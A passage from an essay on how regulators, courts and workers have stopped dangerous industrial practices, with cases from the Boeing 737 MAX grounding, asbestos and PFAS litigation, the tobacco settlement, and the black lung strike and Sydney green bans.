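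China and Indonesia grounded the plane on 11 March, the day after the second crash. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on the 12th. That day the FAA said it had no basis for grounding the plane, and Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called President Trump to argue that it was safe. Canada closed its airspace to the plane on the 13th, and the United States grounded it a few hours later. The FAA said that satellite data and evidence from the wreckage had shown similarities between the two crashes.

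The new data may have been enough to persuade the FAA to ground the plane, but by then almost every other regulator had already done so on less evidence. Those regulators had no reason to protect Boeing, and some may have enjoyed embarrassing it. If the decision had been the FAA's alone, the plane would probably have flown for longer.

Boeing kept building the plane and repeatedly predicted that it would return to service within months. In December 2019 the head of the FAA, Stephen Dickson, told Muilenburg that the company's timetable was unrealistic and seemed designed to push the agency into acting faster. Boeing dismissed Muilenburg later that month and stopped production in January. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final certificate for each new MAX.

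The American grounding lasted about 20 months, until 18 November 2020. The order that lifted it required Boeing to change the software so that it compared two sensors, could act only once each time it detected a problem, and could not overpower the pilot. Airlines had to install the new software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors, make a flight without passengers and train pilots in a simulator. Europe lifted its grounding in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. Boeing estimated its own losses at about $20 billion.

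The grounding cost Boeing more than any fine the FAA could plausibly have imposed. Nobody had to search for violations, because an airliner cannot carry passengers in secret. Regulators could keep the plane on the ground because fewer than 400 were in service and airlines could use older aircraft, but the FAA could not have grounded every Boeing jet.

### Do inspections and fines work?

Most regulators spend their time on inspections and small fines. It is hard to measure how well these work because inspectors tend to visit the worst workplaces, often just after an accident. Simply comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones would therefore make inspections look harmful. Comparing the same workplace before and after an inspection would make inspections look too effective, since an unusually bad year is usually followed by a more normal one.

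*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided both problems. California's workplace safety agency had randomly chosen some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. The researchers matched 409 of them with 409 similar employers that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4% and injury costs fell 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. Inspected companies were no more likely to fail, and the study found no loss of jobs or sales, although it could have missed a small one.

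Fines also affect companies that don't receive them. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. In the year after an additional fine in a state, the rate of violations there fell by about two-thirds. Mills that weren't fined improved almost as much as the one that was, apparently because they now believed the regulator was serious. Warnings and other penalties without a fine had no detectable effect. Most mills were already complying most of the time, so the two-thirds reduction applied to a small number of violations.

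Publicity can have a similar effect. From 2009 the federal agency, OSHA, generally issued a press release when an employer's penalties exceeded a threshold of about $40,000 in most regions. Employers just above and just below the threshold had behaved similarly, but only those above it got the bad publicity. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared workplaces near the two groups. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations at later inspections. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. Employers seem to have feared the reaction of their own workers, so part of the pressure came from outside the agency.

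These studies give good evidence that modest enforcement changes how companies follow ordinary safety and pollution rules. Fitting a guard to a machine costs little compared with the business it protects. But the company in the earlier example earns $10 million a day from the product it has to stop selling, so it would earn back a $40,000 fine in about six minutes.

### When regulators could do it

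Regulators won the most compliance from companies when they could block sales or use and the public could manage without the product for a while. Airlines had other planes, and Volkswagen's customers could buy another make. In 1973 the public had no substitute for the whole car industry, so nobody believed the EPA would use its strongest power until one company broke with the others. A regulator will therefore probably find it easier to block a product while it is new and few people depend on it.

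A regulator also needs information that the company does not control. The EPA learned about converters from suppliers, and about Volkswagen from university engineers. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing's own staff and missed the danger. Random inspections are a cheap way to get independent information, but they would not have caught software that could recognise an inspection, so regulators also need tests that a company cannot predict.

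For a regulator to be enough, the law has to let it act before it has proof of harm, and judges have to accept its reasoning. The EPA's rule on lead in gasoline survived in court by one vote, and another court later overturned the agency's ban on asbestos. Regulators also need something they can count, such as the few hundred refineries that lead passed through or airliners, which each have a registration number. The EPA never managed to stop individual drivers from putting leaded gasoline in cars that required unleaded.

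## When have courts forced an industry to stop, and when have they freed it?

Courts hear liability suits over dangerous products and, through judicial review, decide whether a regulator had the legal power and good enough reasons to issue an order. Losing a liability suit doesn't force a company to stop selling if it can afford the damages. If a company wins on judicial review, it no longer has to obey the order, but the regulator may issue another, as happened after the injunction against the 2010 drilling moratorium.

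Courts have done both to the asbestos industry. Lawsuits drove its largest American producer into bankruptcy in 1982, and in 1991 a court threw out the government's attempt to ban asbestos.

### Asbestos on trial

Asbestos is a fire-resistant mineral fibre that builders once used in insulation, floor tiles and pipes. Clarence Borel began installing asbestos insulation in Texas in 1936. He testified that he blew the dust out of his nostrils by the handful, and that he and his fellow workers thought it dissolved in the lungs. In January 1969 doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and that October he sued eleven manufacturers. He also developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, and died before the trial.

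In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, Judge Wisdom (1973) pointed out for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, that doctors had reported asbestosis among textile workers in the 1920s and among insulation workers by 1934. The manufacturers had argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. The court held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product and must test it. None of the defendants had tested their insulation's effect on the workers who installed it, or warned them during Borel's career.

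The jury set the damages at $79,436. Four companies had already settled for about $20,900, and the remaining six owed the rest. Borel had breathed dust from many products over 33 years, so nobody could say whose fibres had made him ill. The court let the jury hold all six companies responsible for the whole injury, which meant thousands of other workers could sue on the same basis.

Borel's lawyers won largely with published medical research. In the late 1970s, other lawyers obtained the companies' private letters. In 1935, Sumner Simpson, the president of the asbestos company Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". In 1949, Johns-Manville's medical director advised against telling workers that their X-rays showed early lung damage as long as they could still work. With this evidence, juries began to award punitive damages,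 which punish a company and are added to compensation for the harm.

Johns-Manville, the largest of the companies, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It could still pay its ordinary debts, but it faced about 16,500 suits and expected tens of thousands more, at a cost of around $2 billion. The filing froze the suits for years. The company emerged in 1988 and gave much of its stock to a trust for victims. The trust soon ran short of money, and since 1995 it has paid most claimants a tenth or less of the value it assigns to their claims.

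### Lawsuits, rules and the fall in asbestos use

American use of asbestos had collapsed before the EPA tried to ban it. The figures in the table come from two US Geological Survey (USGS) publications, *Asbestos End-Use Statistics* (Matos and Virta, 2005) and *Asbestos* (Flanagan, 2021).

| Year | US use (tonnes) | Events that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 803,000 | *Borel* ruling; EPA bans spraying asbestos insulation on buildings |
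| 1975 | 551,000 | Recession; EPA bans some pipe and boiler insulation |
| 1976 | 659,000 | Economic recovery |
| 1979 | 561,000 | EPA announces that it may restrict asbestos further |
| 1980 | 359,000 | Recession; building slump |
| 1982 | 247,000 | Johns-Manville files for bankruptcy |
| 1983 | 217,000 | Building recovers |
| 1989 | 55,300 | EPA issues its ban |
| 1991 | 34,800 | Fifth Circuit strikes down the ban |
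| 2000 | 14,600 | |

By the time the EPA issued the ban, asbestos use had fallen 93% from its peak. Neither the *Borel* ruling nor the first product ban explains the decline by itself, because use rose by a fifth in 1976 when the economy recovered. Use did not rebound in the next recovery. American builders started almost as many homes in 1983 as in 1979, but manufacturers used 61% less asbestos. Between the two recoveries, lawyers had found the incriminating letters and filed thousands of suits. Regulators had also tightened workplace limits and banned asbestos in patching compounds, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the decline came from lawsuits and how much from regulation.

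The best evidence that lawsuits reduced asbestos use comes from the years after October 1991, when a court overturned the EPA's 1989 ban. Three days after the ruling, the A/C Pipe Producers Association told manufacturers in *Court of Appeals Reverses EPA's Ban on Asbestos-Cement Pipe* (1991) that they were free to continue. They used 3,700 tonnes of asbestos in pipe that year and 2,000 the next. Total use fell another 58% by 2000, while lawsuits continued and no general ban was in force. Some companies had already paid to switch to other materials, and workplace limits remained, so this is strong evidence only that the 1989 ban was unnecessary for most of the decline. Matos and Virta attribute the decline to a combination of regulation, health concerns and liability, and say that liability encouraged the search for alternatives.

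Other countries gave up asbestos more slowly than the United States. By 2000, American consumption had fallen to 4% of its 1980 level, while world consumption had fallen to 31% (Virta, 2003, *Worldwide asbestos supply and consumption trends from 1900 to 2000*). In many of the countries that still used the most asbestos, injured workers had little chance of suing, but safety rules were also weaker and the construction industry was growing.

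Lawsuits put less pressure on the last American users of raw asbestos, which by 2018 were all chlorine manufacturers. They kept the asbestos inside their own plants, where most of the people at risk were employees, and American law generally bars employees from suing their employer over a work-related disease. They also had less to fear from customers, who never handled the fibre.

### The ban that failed and the ban that survived

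The EPA took ten years to write its 1989 asbestos ban, reviewing more than a hundred studies and compiling a 45,000-page record. It estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 148 lives, a figure that discounts lives saved in the future. That comes to between $3 million and $5.4 million per life.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would adequately protect people. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Smith (1991) wrote for the Fifth Circuit that the agency had compared a near-total asbestos ban only with no further regulation, and had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save. The EPA expected the ban on asbestos pipe to save about three lives, at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each. The agency replied that the ban would save more people after 2000,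 when its calculations stopped, but it had not estimated how many. It had also declined to weigh the risks of substitutes, some of which also caused cancer.

The court struck down most of the ban, and the EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under that part of the law for 25 years. Many officials and campaigners concluded that no agency could satisfy a court's demand to weigh costs against benefits. Rothschild (2023) disputes this in *Unreasonable Risk*, using the agency's archives to argue that the EPA had enough information to justify the ban but refused to put numbers on many of the benefits. Her account fits the court's complaints about missing figures. But the judges also wanted the EPA to evaluate every milder option, and counting more of the ban's benefits would not have met that demand.

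In 2016, Congress removed the law's "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a chemical's risk was unreasonable. In return, the chemical industry got broader preemption of state rules, which by then numbered more than 1,100. Rothschild thinks the Democrats who made this trade had misread the asbestos case and conceded too much.

In March 2024 the EPA used the new law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported. American companies were then using 500 tonnes or less a year, according to the USGS (2025). The chemical industry challenged the ban in court as too strict, and a steelworkers' union and health groups challenged it as too weak. The Trump administration asked the court to wait while it reconsidered the rule, then dropped the reconsideration in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan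 to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025).

Olin, a chlorine maker, withdrew its own suit in May 2026 and instead asked the EPA for two more years. The trade associations dropped one of their claims that month because companies were already complying with the requirement that claim challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026).

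On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every remaining challenge to the EPA's asbestos ban. Federal plaintiffs need standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court could remedy. The trade associations had not shown which of their members the ban harmed, and Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, refused to infer it. Olin could easily have shown an injury, as Gelman (2026) notes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, but it had left the case. The ban is therefore in force, but the court has not decided whether the EPA had good enough reasons for it. The losing parties can still ask for a rehearing or appeal to the Supreme Court.

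### PFAS and the Tennant farm

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals that hardly break down in nature. Manufacturers put them in firefighting foam and stain-resistant fabrics, and the chemical company DuPont used one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. Wilbur Tennant, a nearby farmer, was losing cattle that drank from a stream below a DuPont landfill. In 1999 his lawyer, Robert Bilott, sued the company.

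DuPont had to hand over about 110,000 pages of documents. They showed that its researchers had linked PFOA to enlarged livers in animals by the early 1960s, and that the company had found the chemical in local drinking water in 1984 but had not told residents. DuPont settled with the Tennant family in 2001. Bilott sent the evidence to the EPA and filed a new suit for the people who drank the water.

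The EPA accused DuPont of withholding information about the risks. In 2005 the company agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA called the penalty the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained, but DuPont later settled with injured residents for about 41 times the two sums combined.

That settlement depended on an unusual bargain in which DuPont agreed in 2004 to pay for an independent panel of scientists to study the residents. About 69,000 of them gave blood samples and medical histories. If the panel found a probable link between PFOA and a disease, DuPont could no longer deny that PFOA could cause that disease in the residents. By 2012 the panel had found probable links to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. More than 3,500 people sued. DuPont lost the first three trials, and in 2017 it and Chemours,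 a company it had created from its chemicals business, settled the rest for $671 million.

The large payments came too late to explain why DuPont stopped using PFOA. In 2006, DuPont and seven other companies promised the EPA they would eliminate the chemical by 2015, and DuPont finished in 2013, before the first trial. The Tennant documents had prompted both the EPA's case and the residents' first suit, so the lawsuits probably had more effect by exposing information than by costing DuPont money. DuPont replaced PFOA with another PFAS, GenX, which later turned up in drinking water in North Carolina.

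3M, which had supplied DuPont with PFOA, decided in 2000 to stop making it and a related chemical after sharing worrying data with the EPA. DuPont responded by making its own PFOA. 3M kept making other PFAS, and in December 2022 it announced it would stop making all of them by the end of 2025. Six months after that announcement, it agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion.

3M put its annual PFAS sales at $1.3 billion and its operating margin on them, before depreciation, at about 16%. That is about $210 million a year, so the settlement would have consumed nearly 50 years of earnings from PFAS. When 3M announced its withdrawal, it cited tightening regulation and customers' preferences, and the prospect of more lawsuits gave it another good reason to stop. But PFAS made up less than 4% of its sales, and a company that made nothing else would have found it much harder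 to stop.

### Tobacco after the settlement

For four decades, American cigarette companies rarely lost a lawsuit brought by a smoker. They argued that smokers knew the risks, and they could outspend any individual plaintiff. In the 1990s, state governments sued to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers, which made it harder to blame the plaintiffs for choosing to smoke. Under the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, the largest companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. They also gave up billboards, cartoon characters and branded clothing, and opened millions of internal documents to the public.

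The companies passed much of the cost on to smokers, raising wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack on the day of the signing. They also moved their marketing into shops. Their spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003, mostly through discounts, which weakened the effect of the price rise.

Smoking among high school students rose during the 1990s to 36% in 1997, then fell to 22% by 2003. Higher prices and the loss of youth-oriented advertising probably contributed, but several states also raised cigarette taxes. The share of adults who smoked fell from 24.1% in 1998 to 20.9% in 2005, or about half a percentage point a year, roughly the same rate as since 1965. The settlement changed how companies sold cigarettes and may have kept many teenagers from starting, but it did not noticeably speed up the decline among adults.

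The federal government brought its own case against the tobacco companies under a racketeering law written to fight organised crime. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. She ordered them to publish corrections and to stop calling cigarettes "light" or "low tar". She could not make them give up the $280 billion in past profits that the government had sought, because an appeals court had ruled that the law allowed only orders to prevent future violations.

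The companies appealed until June 2010, by which time a separate act of Congress had banned the misleading labels. They kept disputing the wording of the corrections, which first appeared in newspapers in November 2017, eleven years after the judgment. Few readers probably learned much from them that late. Neither the settlement nor the judgment stopped anyone from selling cigarettes.

### Why damages often come too late

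Liability deters a company only if its managers expect it to pay while they still care about the cost. Asbestosis, for example, generally appears 10 to 25 years or more after a worker first breathes the fibres. Suppose a company causes harm today for which it will owe $100 million in 30 years. If its investments earn 7% a year, it needs to set aside only about $13 million now. The managers who made the decision will probably have retired by the time the company pays.

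A company will generally owe nothing unless plaintiffs can prove that its product more likely than not caused their disease. If a town has 100 cases of a cancer from other causes and a factory adds 60, each of the 160 patients has a 37.5% chance of having been made ill by the factory. All 160 could lose, even though the factory caused 60 of the cancers. If it had added 150 cases, the chance would be 60%, and all 250 patients could win. The cause of mesothelioma is easier to prove because most cases come from asbestos. The panel in West Virginia also helped the residents, though each still had to show that PFOA had caused their own illness.

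In a 1991 asbestos case, California's highest court ruled that a manufacturer can also defend itself against a claim of failure to warn by proving that science could not have revealed the risk when it sold the product, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. The defence seems fair to a company that took reasonable care, but it could reward one that avoided looking for risks. *Borel* reduced that incentive by requiring manufacturers to test their products.

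Bankruptcy limits what victims can collect. By 2002 about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims in the United States, and companies and insurers had spent some $70 billion on them. According to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar, and the rest went to lawyers and other costs. As the original manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers pursued companies with weaker connections to asbestos.

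Even a rich company can try to use bankruptcy to limit its liabilities. Johnson & Johnson recalled some of its baby powder in 2019 after government tests, according to Rothschild, found asbestos in it. The company denied that its powder contained asbestos, but it put the lawsuits into a new subsidiary that declared bankruptcy in 2021. Courts rejected that plan and two later ones, most recently in 2025. The people suing, some of whom were dying, had to wait in the meantime.

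Despite these limits, the threat of liability can work without a regulator or a new law. But it is poorly suited to a hazard that might kill many people at once, because a court can act only after the harm and the company could never pay the damages.

### How companies use judicial review

Companies can gain from challenging a rule even when they expect to lose. Suppose a rule would cost a company $50 million a year, and a lawsuit costs $3 million and lasts two years. If the court suspends the rule during the suit, the company saves $100 million, so the suit is worth filing if the chance of a suspension is above 3%. Courts do not suspend rules automatically, and in the vinyl chloride case they allowed only a three-month delay.

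The benzene industry delayed a stricter limit for much longer by winning in court. Benzene, an ingredient of petrol and a common industrial chemical, causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA, the workplace safety agency, cut the limit from 10 parts per million to 1. It had no good measurements of the danger at 10 parts, so it assumed that no level was safe and chose the lowest one that companies could feasibly reach. The Supreme Court rejected the new limit in 1980 by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA first had to find a significant risk at the existing level. He suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly too small to count, while one in a thousand might well be enough.

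OSHA issued the same limit again in 1987, this time estimating that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working lifetime would kill about 95 of every 1,000 workers. The court had improved the agency's reasoning, but the old limit stayed in place for nine more years. The ruling did not require certainty, and OSHA might have avoided much of the delay by making such an estimate the first time.

The Supreme Court gave companies another advantage in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Since 1984, federal judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means, although they may still find an agency's view persuasive. An agency that applies an old law to a new hazard now runs a greater risk that a judge will read the law more narrowly.

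Two months before it dismissed the asbestos challenges, the Fifth Circuit struck down a similar EPA ban on most uses of methylene chloride, a solvent that has killed people who used it to strip paint. The judges rejected the agency's decisions to judge the chemical as a whole instead of separately for each use, and to assume that workers wore no protective equipment. They also relied on *Loper Bright* to decide for themselves whether the EPA had enough evidence to call the risk "unreasonable", according to the National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026).

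The EPA might have lost even without *Loper Bright*, because the court thought the law clearly required a separate judgment for each use, and judges never had to accept an agency's reading of a clear law. But the court's ruling will make other chemical bans harder to defend, at least in that circuit. The industry's trade association said the ruling confirmed that the law did not aim for zero risk. Chemical Processing's *EPA’s Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned* reported that Toxic-Free Future, a campaign group, said the ruling would expose people to a deadly chemical.

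Some industries sue their regulators far more often than others. For his 2025 study *Administrative Law as a Choice of Business Strategy*, Parrillo searched court records for challenges to the main federal health and safety agencies, mostly from 2013 to 2021. Coal mines, power companies and trucking firms sued routinely, while drugmakers, airlines, carmakers and nuclear plant operators rarely did. He found that companies seldom sue when they will need the same agency's goodwill for years and when the rule protects their own customers. An airline benefits if passengers trust the safety regulator, but a chemical plant gains much less from a rule that protects its workers or neighbours. Companies that avoid court may still influence their regulator in private, so a low number of lawsuits does not necessarily mean that the rules are strict or that companies comply willingly.

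### When a court kept a rule alive

Courts can also stop a government from abandoning a restriction. In 1977 the US Department of Transportation required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with some 1982 models. The carmakers planned to put automatic belts in nearly all their cars, mostly a type that drivers could detach and leave undone. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled the requirement, reasoning that these belts might save few lives.

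Insurance companies sued because they paid for many of the injuries. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs good reasons to withdraw a rule, just as it does to issue one. All nine justices agreed that the department should have considered requiring airbags if detachable belts did not work. The court said the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag".

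The ruling did not itself require airbags, but without the insurers' victory the government would have had no rule to replace. In 1984 the department issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection starting with the 1987 models, and in 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. Carmakers also sped up adoption by dropping their opposition as customers began to ask for airbags. The federal road safety agency estimates that airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017.

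The principle still restrains governments. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit kept a soot limit in force, rejecting both industry's challenge and the Trump administration's request to cancel it, as Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule* reported.

A rule's supporters can defend it this way only if they have standing, and the insurers could show exactly what accidents cost them. People who face a small or uncertain risk have a harder time showing harm. In the 2026 asbestos case, a firefighters' union cited federal data showing that firefighters develop mesothelioma at twice the normal rate. The court dismissed its claim of future harm as too speculative, according to Gelman.

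## What have workers and insiders been able to force?

Employees who want a dangerous practice to stop do not need a court's permission to refuse to work. They can also provide evidence that outsiders can't get, and tell inspectors when a company breaks the rules. But a restriction can eliminate their jobs, so they sometimes side with the company.

### The black lung strike

Black lung is scarring of the lungs caused by breathing coal dust. Britain began compensating miners for it in 1943, but most American doctors still treated miners' breathlessness as a normal part of the job or blamed it on smoking. In 1968 a heart specialist, I. E. Buff, told the governor of West Virginia that only four miners in the state's history had received compensation for the disease, according to Nyden's *Rank-and-File Rebellions in the Coalfields, 1964-80*.

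That November an explosion at a mine near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men. A group of miners then founded the Black Lung Association and hired a lawyer to help draft a compensation bill. Their union, the United Mine Workers, did little to help. According to *Black Lung Movement*, an entry in the state's online encyclopedia, e-WV, convention delegates had been asking the union to take up black lung since 1942, but its leaders had ignored or sidetracked them. In January 1969 a union official warned that the union could expel anyone who joined the association.

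On 18 February a miner at the East Gulf mine poured the water out of his lunch pail, a traditional signal to refuse a shift, and everyone walked out. By the end of the week 12,000 miners were on strike. Governor Arch Moore offered to put the issue first on the agenda in July if the current bill failed, but miners interrupted him with shouts of "No law, no work", as Peeks reported in *Coal Miners Sound Call Of "No Law, No Work"* (1969).

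A committee of the state's lower house approved a weak bill on 26 February. Two days later the full house passed a much stronger one by 94 votes to 1. By the time the state senate debated it in March, 40,000 of West Virginia's 43,000 miners were striking illegally. The senate tried to weaken the bill, but on the last day of the session both houses passed a bill close to the stronger version. The miners stayed out until Moore signed it a few days later.

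Congress passed the federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act in December. The act limited coal dust, compensated sick miners, protected the jobs of those who reported unsafe conditions, and let inspectors close dangerous mines. Mine owners argued that stricter rules would make them uncompetitive, but the bill passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 389 to 4. President Nixon threatened to veto it over the cost of compensation, and 1,200 miners went on strike (Lawyers, Guns & Money, *This Day in Labor History*, 2013). Nixon signed it on 30 December.

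The strike almost certainly forced the state law through, since legislators strengthened the bill within days as more mines shut. The federal act had several causes. President Johnson's administration had already proposed a mine safety bill in 1968, before the explosion. In e-WV's *Coal Mine Health and Safety Legislation*, Ken Hechler, a West Virginia congressman who fought for the act, credited the strike, television coverage of the disaster, doctors' testimony and the widows he brought to Washington. Nyden thinks Congress also feared a larger strike across several states.

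The miners had unusual power because the state depended on coal and almost all of them stopped work at once, so the companies could not replace them. They also demanded something specific that the legislature could grant within weeks.

### The Sydney green bans

Building workers in Sydney stopped projects without getting any law passed. In June 1971 the New South Wales branch of the Builders Labourers' Federation refused to work on a housing development at Kelly's Bush, bushland on the city's Lower North Shore. The National Museum of Australia's *First green bans* calls this the world's first green ban, meaning a refusal to work on a project that would damage the environment or a community. When the developer considered using non-union labour, workers on one of its office buildings threatened to leave it unfinished.

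Over the next four years the union imposed more than forty green bans, which held up an estimated $3 billion of development, according to Hogg in *Green Bans Forever*. The estimate comes from a book published by a conservation group, and it measures the value of the projects, not what the delays cost developers. Another union, whose members drove Sydney's bulldozers, gave the labourers crucial help.

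A green ban worked much like a pause, and local residents decided when to lift it. In April 1972 the union banned work in Kings Cross, where the developer Frank Theeman planned townhouses and a mall. The National Trust, which campaigns to protect historic buildings, backed a $20 million scheme for part of Victoria Street in 1973, but residents objected because it included no low-cost rental housing, so the union kept the ban. Squatters occupied the empty houses and resisted police and hired thugs. Theeman complained in the *Sydney Morning Herald* that he was a victim of "complete anarchy".

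Newspapers argued that a union had no right to overrule projects the authorities had approved. The objection had some force, because voters could not remove the union's leaders and the people who might have lived or worked in the new buildings had no say. The union's secretary, Jack Mundey, replied that democracy had to mean more than voting every three or four years. The members supported him, and at one meeting 800 labourers voted to demand more control over what they built.

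Developers and politicians failed to break the bans. The union's own national leaders ended them by taking over the New South Wales branch in 1974–75 and removing its officials, according to the Commons Library's *Green Bans Timeline*. The IWW, a radical union, notes that property developers approved of the takeover. The building boom was also ending. During the boom, a labourer who refused one job could easily find another, and some people in the industry had welcomed the bans because building materials were scarce.

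Many of the sites survived. The state government eventually bought Kelly's Bush for the public, and Reason in Revolt's *Green Bans* lists the Botanic Gardens, Centennial Park and the historic district of The Rocks among the places the bans protected. New South Wales also passed stronger heritage and planning laws in the late 1970s. The bans had lasted long enough for the government and public to change their minds about what was worth keeping.

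### Phosphorus matches

The best-known strike in the match industry did not remove the industry's worst hazard, white phosphorus. Many nineteenth-century matches contained it, and its fumes could rot a worker's jawbone, a disease called phossy jaw. In July 1888 about 1,400 women and girls walked out of the Bryant & May factory in east London, soon after the campaigner Annie Besant published an article about their low pay and the fines managers took from it. Within about two weeks the company agreed to end the fines and provide a separate room for meals, so workers would no longer eat beside the phosphorus. The company kept using phosphorus because the strikers had mainly complained about pay and treatment.

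Britain did not ban white phosphorus matches until 1908, and the ban took effect in 1910. It came late partly because customers liked the matches, which were cheap and lit almost anywhere. Manufacturers could already make safety matches with red phosphorus, which is far less toxic, but these lit only on a prepared surface. The companies also hid the harm. In 1898 a court fined Bryant & May about £25 for failing to report 17 cases of phossy jaw, six of them fatal.

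That same year two French chemists patented a match that would strike anywhere without white phosphorus. France's state match monopoly soon adopted it, and Bryant & May had stopped using white phosphorus by about 1901. Manufacturers elsewhere still worried about competitors that kept using white phosphorus, which was cheaper. Seven European countries dealt with this by agreeing in the Berne Convention of 1906 to ban white phosphorus matches together. Britain refused to join at first, then passed its own ban and signed, by which time its largest manufacturer had little to lose.

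In 1910, the economist John Andrews published a report documenting more than 100 cases of phosphorus poisoning in the United States. Congress doubted it had the power to ban a product made within a single state, so in 1912 it imposed a tax of two cents per hundred on white phosphorus matches, enough to make them unsaleable. The Diamond Match Company had removed another obstacle in 1911 by giving up its American patent on the substitute.

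The 1888 strikers might have ended the use of phosphorus sooner if they had demanded it, but the company would have had to accept a match that customers liked less. Sick workers and investigators supplied the evidence for a ban, and chemists and diplomats later made the ban much cheaper for companies.

### Evidence from dial painters and insulators

At the United States Radium Corporation in New Jersey, women painted watch dials with radium paint and shaped their brushes with their lips. Several developed anaemia and decaying jaws. In 1924 the company hired Cecil Drinker, a Harvard physiologist, who found radioactive dust throughout the factory and abnormal blood in nearly all the workers he tested. The company tried to stop him publishing and told the state labour department that his report had found the women in perfect health. Drinker published his findings in 1925. That same year the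 county medical examiner, Harrison Martland, found radium in dial painters' bodies.

Five former painters sued in 1927. The company argued that they had sued too late, because New Jersey's deadline was two years and their illnesses had taken longer than that to appear. After heavy newspaper coverage, the company settled in 1928, paying each painter $10,000, plus $600 a year and medical costs.

Companies stopped having dial painters shape brushes with their lips, but manufacturers went on making radium dials into the 1960s. In 1941 the US National Bureau of Standards used the dial painters' cases to set a limit of 0.1 micrograms of radium in a worker's body. The women's evidence made the work safer for later workers, but it came too late to help many of the women themselves.

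A few cases can reveal a rare disease, but showing that a job causes a common one, such as lung cancer, requires a list of everyone who did the job, including those who stayed healthy. Asbestos insulators often moved between building sites and employers, so no single company had such a list, but their union did. In the early 1960s, union locals in New York and New Jersey gave Irving Selikoff, a physician at Mount Sinai Hospital, access to their records.

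Selikoff and his colleagues traced 632 men who had joined the trade before 1943. By the end of 1962, 45 of them had died of cancer of the lung or pleura (the lining around the lungs), compared with 6.6 expected from death rates in the general population. Selikoff had started from the union's membership rolls, so manufacturers could not claim that he had studied only patients who came to him sick. The study became central evidence in the asbestos lawsuits and helped persuade OSHA to limit asbestos in 1972. But it could measure the cancers only after they had killed people, two decades or more after the men started work.

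### Getting the rules enforced

The coal dust limits worked for about three decades. Among miners with at least 25 years underground, the share with the most severe form of black lung fell from nearly 3.5% in 1974 to 0.33% in 2000. By 2012 it had climbed back to 3.23% (Arnold 2016, *A Scourge Returns*).

Terry Lilly, a former foreman, blamed the decline of the union. When it was stronger, he had felt able to halt work in unsafe conditions. He told Arnold that mine officials had instructed him to alter dust readings. He said someone would warn the crew by phone when an inspector arrived, and the miners would hang curtains and put the dust monitors under air vents. A spokesman for the National Mining Association said nobody in the industry told employees to ignore safety standards.

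Lilly is only one witness, and the rise in disease had other likely causes. Miners were working longer hours and cutting thinner seams, so they ground through more rock containing silica, which also scars the lungs. But broader studies support his view that unions matter for enforcement. American workers can ask OSHA to inspect their workplace, and a representative can accompany the inspector. Someone who complains alone risks angering the boss for a benefit that all the other workers share, which is the problem Olson described. A union can make the complaint and protect the person who raised it.

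In *Enforcing OSHA* (1991), the economist David Weil compared unionised factories with similar non-union ones. Inspectors were more likely to visit the unionised factories, examined them more closely and imposed higher penalties for violations. In Becker's terms, a union raises *p*, the chance that someone catches a violation.

More inspections do not by themselves prove that fewer people get hurt. *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), by the legal scholar Alison Morantz, estimates that unionised underground coal mines in America had 14% to 32% fewer serious traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths than comparable non-union mines between 1993 and 2010. The range for deaths is wide because fatal accidents are rare. But unionised mines reported more injuries in total, which suggests that miners at non-union mines were not reporting minor ones.

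### When unions side with employers

The mine workers' union had a financial reason to avoid conflict over black lung. Its leaders had agreed to tie the industry's contributions to the union pension plan to the leaders' ability to limit strikes, according to an article on the history website Bunk. In *Digging Our Own Graves* (2020), the sociologist Barbara Ellen Smith argues that the union's post-war pact with the larger coal companies let them mechanise freely, which led to mass unemployment and more lung disease.

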